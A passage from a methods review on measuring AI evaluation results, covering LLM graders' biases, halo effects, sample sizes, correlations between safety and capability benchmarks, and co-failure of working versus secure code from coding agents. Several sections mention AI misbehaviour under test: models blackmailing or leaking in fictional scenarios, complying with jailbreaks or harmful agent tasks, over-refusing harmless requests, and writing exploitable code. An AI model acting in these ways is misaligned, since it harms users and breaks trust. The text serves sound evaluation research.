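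*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports that language models used as graders were more dependable at choosing the better of two models on mathematical tasks than at judging single answers. But averaging over many answers removes only the grading errors that are unrelated to which system wrote the response. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 graders, made from language models and from *reward models*, which score responses for use in training. Each grader scored the responses of 63 systems to 500 instructions. They compared the resulting rankings of systems with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous responses. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

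The best grader reached a tau of 0.83, but graders that did better on single outputs did not always rank systems better. Most graders strongly favored Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the graders was 38th. Graders whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Some graders also exaggerated real differences. When people preferred one system over another about 80% of the time, a grader based on Llama-3.1-405B tended to favor it more than 90% of the time.

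*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines single verdicts and rankings on the same data. Five graders judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Cohen's kappa measures each grader's agreement with the human votes on single comparisons, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human votes clearly favored one system in 23 pairs of systems. The last column gives the number of these pairs on which the grader agreed with the human votes, out of those where it also had a clear preference.

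| Grader | Kappa, single verdicts | Tau, ranking of systems | Clear preferences that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual human votes but ranked the systems almost as people did. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems, 25 of their verdicts reliably reproduced the human preference. Human votes needed a sample of 50 or more to do so for eight pairs. Much of the two graders' disagreement with the votes was therefore noise, some of it from the human voters, because each comparison had only one vote. Luna failed to reproduce the human preference reliably for 16 pairs at any sample size tested. It strongly favored Anthropic's systems,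 and collecting more verdicts does not remove this kind of bias.

### Grading errors that weaken or create co-failure

Suppose a grader catches a share $t$ of the real failures and wrongly fails a share $w$ of the good responses. A model with failure rate $a$ then receives a measured rate of

$$a' = w + (t - w)\,a$$

If $t$ and $w$ are the same for every model and $t$ is larger than $w$, the measured rates rise in a straight line with the true rates. Apart from sampling noise, this leaves the models' ranking and the correlation across models unchanged. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that constant grader behavior is enough to identify the correct ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more.

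Grader errors can lower phi, the correlation between two kinds of failure on the same prompts. If separate graders for safety and truthfulness each catch 90% of failures and wrongly fail 10% of good responses, and their errors are unrelated, the covariance shrinks to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its true value. For a model whose true failure rates are both 20% and whose true phi is 0.50, the measured rates are both 26% and the measured phi is 0.27.

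A single grader that scores both dimensions can have the opposite effect. Suppose two failures are unrelated and each occurs in 10% of responses, but the grader fails a random 5% of responses on both dimensions because of an awkward tone. Each measured rate rises to 14.5% and the joint rate to about 6%, compared with the 2.1% expected if the measured failures were independent. The measured phi is 0.31, although the real one is zero. If some models have an awkward tone more often than others, the same error also pushes their average scores on the two dimensions in the same direction.

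Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, which E. L. Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the graders score one criterion at a time to avoid it.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four graders, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in a single pass. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a more complete response may also be more correct. Scoring the criteria separately changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models intact, which Feuer and colleagues take as evidence that the single pass was not the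 cause. Asking the same grader to score each criterion separately may therefore not solve the problem.

Other studies are more favorable to language models as graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures halo in twelve language models grading essays, using a residual correlation intended to exclude real differences in quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. When people and models graded the same two sets of essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two language models separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four. Halo depends on the grader, so testers need to measure it for the grader they use.

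Using two different graders does not guarantee independent errors either. On comparisons where the three cheaper graders in the Han and Kim study all chose a winner, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. But Han and Kim point out that when a voter makes an unusual choice, every good grader will disagree with it. The three graders all reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of systems, so voter noise probably explains a good part of the excess.

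### Errors that differ from model to model

Grading errors leave the correlation across models intact only if they affect all the models alike. Recent studies of safety graders show that the errors often differ between models. Afrasyab graded the same 3,534 clinical answers with GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet labeled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The gap between the two graders' unsafe rates was 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers but less than 5 points for Grok 4.3's. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the disputed answers and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could judge.

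The choice of grader also changed the measured benefit of the safety prompt. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 points with GPT-5.4-nano as the grader and by 13.1 points with Sonnet. Because the rate fell with both graders, we can be more confident that the prompt helped than about how much it helped.

The wording of the grading instructions can matter as much as the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, under twelve versions of a grading prompt that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek was almost always ranked least safe and MiniMax M2 safest, but the order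 of the four models between them was less certain. In 84% of simulated resamples of the requests, at least two versions of the prompt ranked GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. Zhang had no human labels, so the study does not establish which version was most accurate.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that design choices rarely affected how accurately ten reasoning models graded answers to factual questions, but consistently affected how lenient they were. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and switching graders changed it by up to 56.1 points. So a grader can keep the same overall accuracy while making more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, which changes both $t$ and $w$.

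*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety graders with 6,642 human labels. The HarmBench grader correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. On some kinds of request, the graders were wrong even though they agreed almost unanimously. The human labels cover only responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to these difficult cases, and the graders would do better on a sample that included obvious refusals.

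To see the effect on the correlation across models, write the measured rates as $a_m + e_m$ and $b_m + h_m$, where $e_m$ and $h_m$ are the grading errors for model $m$. Their covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,b) + \operatorname{Cov}(e,h) + \operatorname{Cov}(a,h) + \operatorname{Cov}(e,b)$$

If the grader is too strict with the same models on both dimensions, $\operatorname{Cov}(e,h)$ is positive and can make unrelated averages look related. Adding prompts will not shrink this covariance, because the errors depend on the models and the grader.

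Repeated grading reduces random changes of verdict but does not remove systematic errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that single verdicts at temperature 1 flip on about 13.6% of questions, and that the least stable questions need 15 or more verdicts. To detect systematic errors, testers need human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a grader wrongly accepts or rejects responses, because a reliability coefficient depends partly on the responses in the sample. To compare models, testers need these error rates separately for each model and each dimension.

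### How many prompts and how many models

Even with perfect grading, co-failures may be too rare to study. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts once each and fails 5% of them on each of two dimensions. If the failures are independent, we expect 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 2.5 co-failures, and have an 8% chance of seeing none. A count of zero is therefore not good evidence that failing on one dimension makes failing on the other less likely.

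Detecting an excess is also hard. Under independence, six or more co-failures would occur about 4% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold for rejecting independence. If co-failures are twice as common as independence predicts, we expect five, and the test would detect the doubling only about 38% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the expected counts are 25 and 50, which are easy to tell apart.

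Collecting ten responses to each of the 1,000 prompts would also raise the expected number to 25. But ten responses to one prompt contain less information about the benchmark as a whole than single responses to ten prompts. The calculation of a confidence interval must therefore use the prompt as the unit, for example by resampling whole prompts with all their responses.

For the correlation across models, the sample size is the number of models $M$. The usual 95% interval comes from the *Fisher transformation*, which converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

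$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M-3}}$$

With 12 models and a correlation of 0.6, $z$ is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.33. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.04 to 1.35, which converts back to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true relation could be almost absent or very strong. With 50 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.39 to 0.75.

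Testing the 12 models on more prompts would make each model's average more precise but would hardly narrow this interval. The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger population. If several come from one developer and share training data, the effective sample is smaller than 12 and the interval should be wider.

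## Safety and capability scores compared across models

A higher score on a safety benchmark may mean that a new model is safer, or only that it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to tell the two apart by correlating safety scores with capability across models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

### A single score for capability

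Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This first component captured 70.8% of the variance, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they computed the rank correlation between the models' safety and capability scores.

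Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's answers match human preferences. MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions, correlated with capability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes, correlated at 0.62. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same. Ren and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks largely measure capability, and that many other safety benchmarks also correlate highly with it.

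The paper's yardstick is the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which is 0.675. A fairer one is the typical correlation between a capability benchmark and the component, since the safety benchmarks are also compared with the component. The component captures 70.8% of the variance, so this correlation is √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench correlates with capability almost as strongly as an ordinary capability benchmark does. Chatbot Arena's correlation is weaker, at 0.62, which leaves about 60% of the variation in ranks unexplained.

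The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. The chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is more than 200 times larger. The correlation could be much weaker among models of similar ability, as it was in XL-SafetyBench.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They add that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

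### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared safety benchmarks with each other. They collected one response per prompt, at temperature 0, from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an item response model with one more parameter than the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha(d - \theta))}$$

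The *discrimination* $\alpha$ sets how sharply a prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If $\alpha$ is 3, a model whose ability is one unit above the prompt's difficulty passes 95% of the time, compared with 73% in the Rasch model, where $\alpha$ is always 1.

This gave every model eight abilities, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The last column of the table gives the grading method of each group of benchmarks:

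| Factor | Benchmarks | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed strings of text |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both sets of scores correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. An average over all the benchmarks hides this trade-off, and a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything.

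The truthfulness factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Because TruthfulQA and HarmBench share no prompts, this correlation cannot show whether a model's unsafe answers are more likely to be false than its safe ones.

Some of the factor structure may come from grading errors that benchmarks share. AdvBench, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer all test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet each belongs to a different factor, and each factor has its own type of grader. Grading the same responses by other methods would help show how much of the structure comes from shared errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, and say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three.

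### From seven models to eighteen

With few models, even a strong correlation may be due to chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of each harmful, multi-step task a model completes.

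Across 18 models, the rate of recognizing harmless records as harmless on R-Judge had almost no rank correlation with safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). The first seven models had seemed to show a trade-off, with models that recognized harmless records more often being less safe on AgentHarm (−0.64). When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in either direction.

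The Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval of about −0.94 to +0.22 for the correlation of −0.64 across seven models, so seven models were too few to establish a negative correlation. The interval for the correlation of +0.02 across 18 models is also wide, from about −0.45 to +0.48, so the larger set does not establish that the two scores are unrelated. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

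Across about 40 models, Wang and colleagues found that capability correlated at −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at +0.34 with resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Within the six developers that had at least four models each, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Even among models of similar capability, safety differed considerably by developer. A correlation over all the models therefore mixes the effect of capability with differences in how companies train their models.

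Another problem is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, but scored only 30% on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed. Low capability does not guarantee a good safety score, however, since Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on the science test and was among the less safe models on AgentHarm.

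### Harmless because unable to act

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a benchmark that separates refusing from failing. It consists of 700 moments from real phone use when an agent's next action matters for safety. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. If the agent taps somewhere irrelevant, it avoids the charge without showing any judgment.

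Tang and colleagues tested eight models and assigned every response to one of these three outcomes. They also measured each model's success rate on ordinary phone tasks. This general capability correlated at 0.906 with the share of moments at which the model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe, and at 0.239 with the share of relevant actions that were safe. The first measure is not a safety score, because a model that always tapped the subscribe button would do perfectly on it. More capable agents seem to be better at finding the relevant button but hardly better at choosing whether to press it.

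The published rates allow the same calculation for two other measures, and for the seven models that remain without AutoGLM 9B, by far the least capable:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, eight models | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant actions, as a share of all moments | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Safe actions, as a share of all moments | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Safe actions, as a share of relevant actions | 0.24 | 0.71 |
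| Moments without an unsafe action | −0.01 | 0.70 |

Most of the gap depends on AutoGLM. It took no relevant action at 71.5% of the moments, but two thirds of the relevant actions it did take were safe. Among the other seven models, the more capable ones also tended to choose more safely. Eight models are too few to show how capability and safety are related, since the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to +0.81. Comparing MobileAgent 3.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence that capability does not guarantee safe choices. Both succeeded on about 53% of ordinary tasks, but 31% of MobileAgent's relevant actions were safe, compared with 88% of Claude's.

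The last row of the table shows how the models would score if an evaluation counted only harm. AutoGLM avoided unsafe actions at 90.5% of the moments, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it took a safe action at only 19% of them, compared with 62% for Gemini. An experiment confirms that models can appear safe because they are unable to do the task. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots in a subset of 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of doing nothing relevant rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

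In the same data, unsafe and irrelevant actions are negatively correlated within each model but positively correlated across models. An action cannot be both unsafe and irrelevant, so phi is negative for every model, ranging from −0.21 to −0.81. Yet the two failure rates correlate at +0.23 across the eight models, or +0.83 without AutoGLM. The negative phi follows from how the outcomes are defined and is not a finding about the models, but a reader with only the averages could easily have guessed that phi was positive.

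### When silence counts as safety

Two scores can also correlate because they count the same event in the same way. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 commercial models on hazardous topics in chemistry and biology. Its defense score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a model keeps to its limits over five rounds of pressure. Its measure of expected harm, which comes from separate questions, is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the average severity of its answers.

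The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.855, so models with stronger defenses seemed to do much less harm. Jin and colleagues point out that the correlation arises partly because both measures count an empty response as safe. Three Claude Opus models returned empty responses in 68 to 79% of the defense turns, which suggests that a filter between the model and the user had removed the text. Across the 12 models, the share of empty turns had a correlation of 0.935 with the defense score.

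Claude Opus 4.5's expected harm depends heavily on how missing answers are scored. The model visibly refused 3.5% of the harm questions and returned empty responses to another 19.5%, leaving 23.0% unanswered. Its expected harm was 58.3, the lowest of any model. If its missing answers had been as severe as its other answers, the figure would have been 73.0, higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. When the same assumption is applied to every model, the correlation between defense and expected harm shrinks to at most about 0.2 in absolute value.

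Which rule is right depends on the question. A user who receives nothing gets no help with doing harm, so the −0.855 fairly describes the services as sold. It is poor evidence about the models themselves, because one filter can raise the first score and lower the second. Defense also correlated only weakly (0.33) with the severity of the answers that models did give, and the correlation was positive, so the better-defended models did not give milder answers when they complied.

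### From factors to mechanisms

Some researchers have even used correlations across models to infer how each model works inside. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five developers on 315 prompts, most of them harmful, in ten languages. They ran most of the models under several sampling settings, making 61 configurations in total, and collected ten responses to each prompt.

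Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis of the results and found one dominant factor. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variation that factor accounts for, was 7.37 times the second, well above their chosen threshold of 3. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through "a shared mechanism" and do not learn a separate safety circuit for each topic. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, which they called borderline.

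The conclusion about mechanisms does not follow from the factor analysis. Suppose every model has three unconnected safeguards, for weapons, fraud and self-harm, and each developer puts equal effort into all three. One developer's safeguards each stop 70% of harmful requests, another's 80% and a third's 90%. Across the models, the three refusal rates correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation in them. But switching off the weapons safeguard in any of these models would leave the other two intact.

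Each model might also use a single mechanism to refuse requests on every topic, with a threshold that its developer sets separately for each one. If one developer is lenient about fraud and another about weapons, refusal rates on the two topics will correlate weakly across models, and the analysis will find several factors. The number of factors describes how models differ from each other and may not match the number of mechanisms inside each model, just as the correlation between fear and avoidance across people did not describe every individual.

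Many of the 61 configurations are also the same model at a different temperature, so they provide less evidence than 61 separate models would. Despite the dominant factor, the models did not all fail in the same areas. Zhang and colleagues ranked 18 categories of harm by difficulty for each configuration, and the agreement between the rankings was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, even though many earlier studies had found models less safe in languages with little training data.

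Zhang and colleagues also cite research that looks inside models, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction, meaning a pattern in the numbers a model computes while processing text, mediates refusal. A later paper reported that this direction carries over between languages. But Zhang and colleagues cite two papers that found additional, weaker directions, and they accept that gaps probably remain for specific types of harm.

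Together, these papers make it plausible that much of refusal depends on a common component, with exceptions. But outside researchers can inspect a model's internal numbers only if its developer has released the weights, and Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models. The case for a shared mechanism in those models therefore depends on their similarity to the open ones. The factor analysis adds little evidence, because separate safeguards of equal strength would have produced the same result.

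Proving that a model refuses harmful requests through a shared mechanism would not show whether its safety and truthfulness fail together. The mechanism would connect its responses to requests about weapons and fraud, which are both matters of safety, but the model could recall facts through quite different mechanisms.

### Weaknesses that many models share

When every model does badly on a topic, readers could also mistake that for co-failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, introduced QH-Bench, which tests how models respond to teenagers in risky situations. It has 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. A language model gives each message or conversation one score from −2 to +2 that combines safety and helpfulness, and a negative score means that the tested model made the risk worse.

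Across 13 open-weight models, average scores on single messages and on conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. There were large exceptions. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single messages and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked third on single messages and eighth on conversations.

Each model received a negative score on between 9 and 14 of the 15 messages about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person, so any two models must have failed on some of the same messages. InternLM2.5-20B failed on 12 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 9, so by the Fréchet bounds they must share at least 6 failures and could share as many as 9.

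This overlap is between two models on one dimension. QH-Bench cannot show how often one response is both unsafe and unhelpful, because its scale merges the two. The conversations are similarly limited because each uses only one of ten ways in which risk can build up over several turns, such as pressure from a supposed friendship or a later reference to something risky. Counting how often failures on two of these occur together therefore requires pairing different conversations, by model or by topic, and the count depends on the pairing.

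### Uses of a correlation across models

Correlations across models are good evidence for other purposes, such as finding redundant benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.89 and put models in nearly the same order, so a tester who has run one benchmark learns little about the ranking from running the other. The two may still cover different kinds of requests, which matters to someone who wants to fix a model rather than rank it.

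Another use is predicting the score of a new model. If two scores correlate at $r$ and have a roughly linear relation, the typical error in predicting one from the other is

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

times the standard deviation of the predicted score. For a correlation of 0.89, the error is 46% of the standard deviation, so the prediction removes more than half of the uncertainty. For 0.62 the error is 78%, and for 0.34 it is 94%, hardly better than guessing the average.

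Predicting a new model's score from a correlation also requires that the new model resemble the old ones. In the agent-safety study, capability correlated at about −0.45 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in the first 21 models, but at +0.07 in the 19 that Wang and colleagues added later. The difference could be due to chance, but the first correlation would have predicted the added models' scores poorly.

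Predicting a benchmark's score from a few of its own prompts works better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the prompts using three quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. After each response, the method picked the prompt that would reveal most about that model's ability. With about ten prompts, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts did. The resulting model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and with 50 prompts, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

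*Safetywashing* used correlations across models to question what benchmarks measure, but such correlations can depend on the scoring rule. When the same R-Judge responses were scored in two ways, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.76 with the official score and at 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless. The official score ignores most correct judgments of harmless records, and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

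A high correlation can also be evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for capability. Both are meant to measure compliance with harmful requests, and the correlation suggests that they do, although the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

Even many averages are a poor guide to which prompts a model fails on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of their 134 models. In 41 pairs, the two models' abilities were so close on all eight benchmarks that a 40-prompt test could not tell them apart. The two models in these pairs still had different outcomes on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts. Some of those differences are noise, but no pair of models differed on fewer than 284 prompts.

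## Studies that score the same output on two dimensions

Some recent studies grade every output on two dimensions and publish how often an output failed on both. These counts let us measure co-failure directly and compare it with what we would have expected from the same models' average scores.

### Working code and secure code

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they made three versions of a software project by removing only the affected functions, the whole files, or a large part of the source code around the flaw. The agent had to write the missing code from a specification that described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether real attacks on it succeeded.

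In one task, an agent had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3's version passed all 14 functional tests, and the model also found and fixed a mistake in its handling of corrupt archives while running its own checks. But its version read the uploaded files with a parser that creates any object named in the file, so all four test attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same parser and passed both the functional tests and the attack tests.

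Each agent attempted every task once. Wu and colleagues published the number of attempts with each combination of outcomes. The other columns below are calculated from those counts, excluding seven attempts that have no score.

| Agent | Functional failures | Security failures | Possible co-failures | Expected if independent | Observed | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 336 | 0 to 40 | 29.9 | 39 | 0.16 |
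| GPT-5.6-Sol | 49 | 334 | 0 to 49 | 36.4 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46 | 340 | 0 to 46 | 34.9 | 37 | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56 | 341 | 0 to 56 | 42.6 | 45 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 118 | 362 | 31 to 118 | 95.1 | 112 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37 | 366 | 0 to 37 | 30.2 | 29 | −0.03 |

Of Claude Fable 5's 450 programs, 40 did not work and 336 were insecure. Given only these totals, the Fréchet bounds put the number of co-failures (programs that failed in both ways) between 0 and 40. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the expected number would be 40 × 336 / 450, or 29.9. The actual number was 39, so all but one of the programs that did not work were insecure, compared with 72% of those that did work. So many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs did not work that at least 31 co-failures were unavoidable, but it had 112, 17 more than expected under independence. Kimi-K3's failures were close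 to independent.

If the 450 tasks were independent, chance would produce an association as strong as Claude's about 1 time in 2,000, and one as strong as GPT-5.6-Sol's about 1 time in 120. But each vulnerability supplies three tasks, so the tasks are related, and chance would produce such associations more often than these figures suggest. The associations for Claude and DeepSeek are probably real, GPT-5.6-Sol's is less certain, and those for the other three agents cannot be distinguished from zero.

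These phi coefficients are much smaller than the 0.88 for the Claude Sonnet 5.5 programs in Al Mamun and Uddin's study, in large part because the failure rates limit how high phi can go. With failure rates of 9% and 75%, phi cannot exceed 0.18, and Claude Fable 5 reached 90% of that. In both studies, nearly all of the programs that did not work were insecure. The results differ mainly for the programs that did work, of which 4% were insecure for Sonnet and 72% for Fable. The Fable tasks came from real vulnerabilities, and Wu and colleagues favored the harder ones when choosing among published cases.

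Users probably worry most about code that works but is insecure, because ordinary use doesn't reveal the problem. The averages alone show that most of Claude's code was of this kind, even though they barely constrain phi. At most 40 of Claude's 336 insecure programs can have been broken, so at least 296 of them, or 66% of all tasks, must have worked. The actual number was 297. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives a range of 244 to 331 working but insecure programs, and the actual number was 250.

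### The same agents compared by their averages

Across the six agents, the functional pass rate correlates at +0.43 with the security pass rate, but the 95% interval runs from −0.58 to +0.92, too wide to show whether agents whose code works more often also write safer code. The correlation also depends on which agents are included. It falls to −0.40 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had by far the lowest functional pass rate, 73.6%. Most of that negative correlation comes from Kimi-K3, which had the highest functional pass rate and the lowest security pass rate. With both agents left out, the correlation across the remaining four is about +0.6.

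Within each agent, by contrast, phi is positive or close to zero. Removing DeepSeek reverses the correlation across agents but does not change the other five phi coefficients.

Pooling all the attempts also allows a comparison of the two levels. The six agents had 306 co-failures, 39 more than the 267 predicted from the pooled failure rates. Using each agent's own failure rates raises the prediction only to 269. Differences between the agents therefore account for about two of the 39 extra co-failures, and the other 37 arose within agents.

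Even the +0.43 correlation partly reflects how the tests score broken code. DeepSeek's security pass rate was 19.3%, well below the 24% of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, mainly because more of its code was broken and broken code rarely passed the security tests. Of DeepSeek's working programs, 24.5% were secure, almost exactly the same share as for those two agents. When security is measured only among working programs, the correlation across the six agents falls to −0.07.

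### How to score code that does not run

A program that does not run cannot be attacked, so testers could reasonably count it as secure, insecure or neither. Wu and colleagues counted any set of tests that could not run as failed. One DeepSeek attempt called a method that does not exist, so the code did not compile and the attempt failed on both dimensions. The security verdict was fair because the code also used the unsafe parser, but code with the safe parser would also have failed on security if it had not compiled.

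Wu and colleagues enforced this rule when they selected tasks. They ran an agent that changed nothing on 762 candidate tasks and required it to fail both sets of tests, which it did on 754. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed and the security tests passed. They removed those eight tasks and the rest of the scenarios they belonged to, so doing nothing counts as a co-failure on every remaining task. Their paper also describes an attempt that implements nothing as passing every security test, which does not match the results of this check.

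The rule is a case of entailment, in which one failure guarantees the other, and it could account for all of the excess co-failures. Suppose ten of Claude's 39 co-failures came from code that never ran. If the testers had counted those ten programs as secure, 29 co-failures would remain, exactly the number then expected under independence. Reclassifying nine of 44 co-failures would remove the excess for GPT-5.6-Sol, as would reclassifying 23 of 112 for DeepSeek. Reclassifying any more would make phi negative.

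Excluding such programs from the calculation has a much smaller effect. Without those ten programs, Claude's phi would be 0.14, and it would stay positive unless at least 37 of the 39 co-failures came from code that never ran. Excluding them also seems fairest for a user deciding whether to trust the code, because an attacker can't exploit a program that does not compile.

The rule may matter a lot here, because tasks that were harder to get working were often easier to make secure. Of the eight families of weakness, memory-safety tasks had the lowest functional pass rate (77.5%) but the highest share of working programs that were secure (44%). Programs that had to fetch data from other servers worked 89.7% of the time, but only 2.7% of the working ones refused to fetch from addresses they should have blocked. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer checks memory bounds as part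 of writing good code, whereas deciding which addresses to refuse requires thinking about how someone might misuse the program.

The size of the task had a similar effect. When GPT-5.6-Sol had to rebuild a large part of the source code instead of filling in functions, its functional pass rate fell from 94.0% to 84.7%, but the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 21% to 36%. Differences like these lower phi, so something else must be raising it. One likely cause is that code that fails to run is scored as insecure, although some tasks within a family may also be harder both to get working and to make secure.

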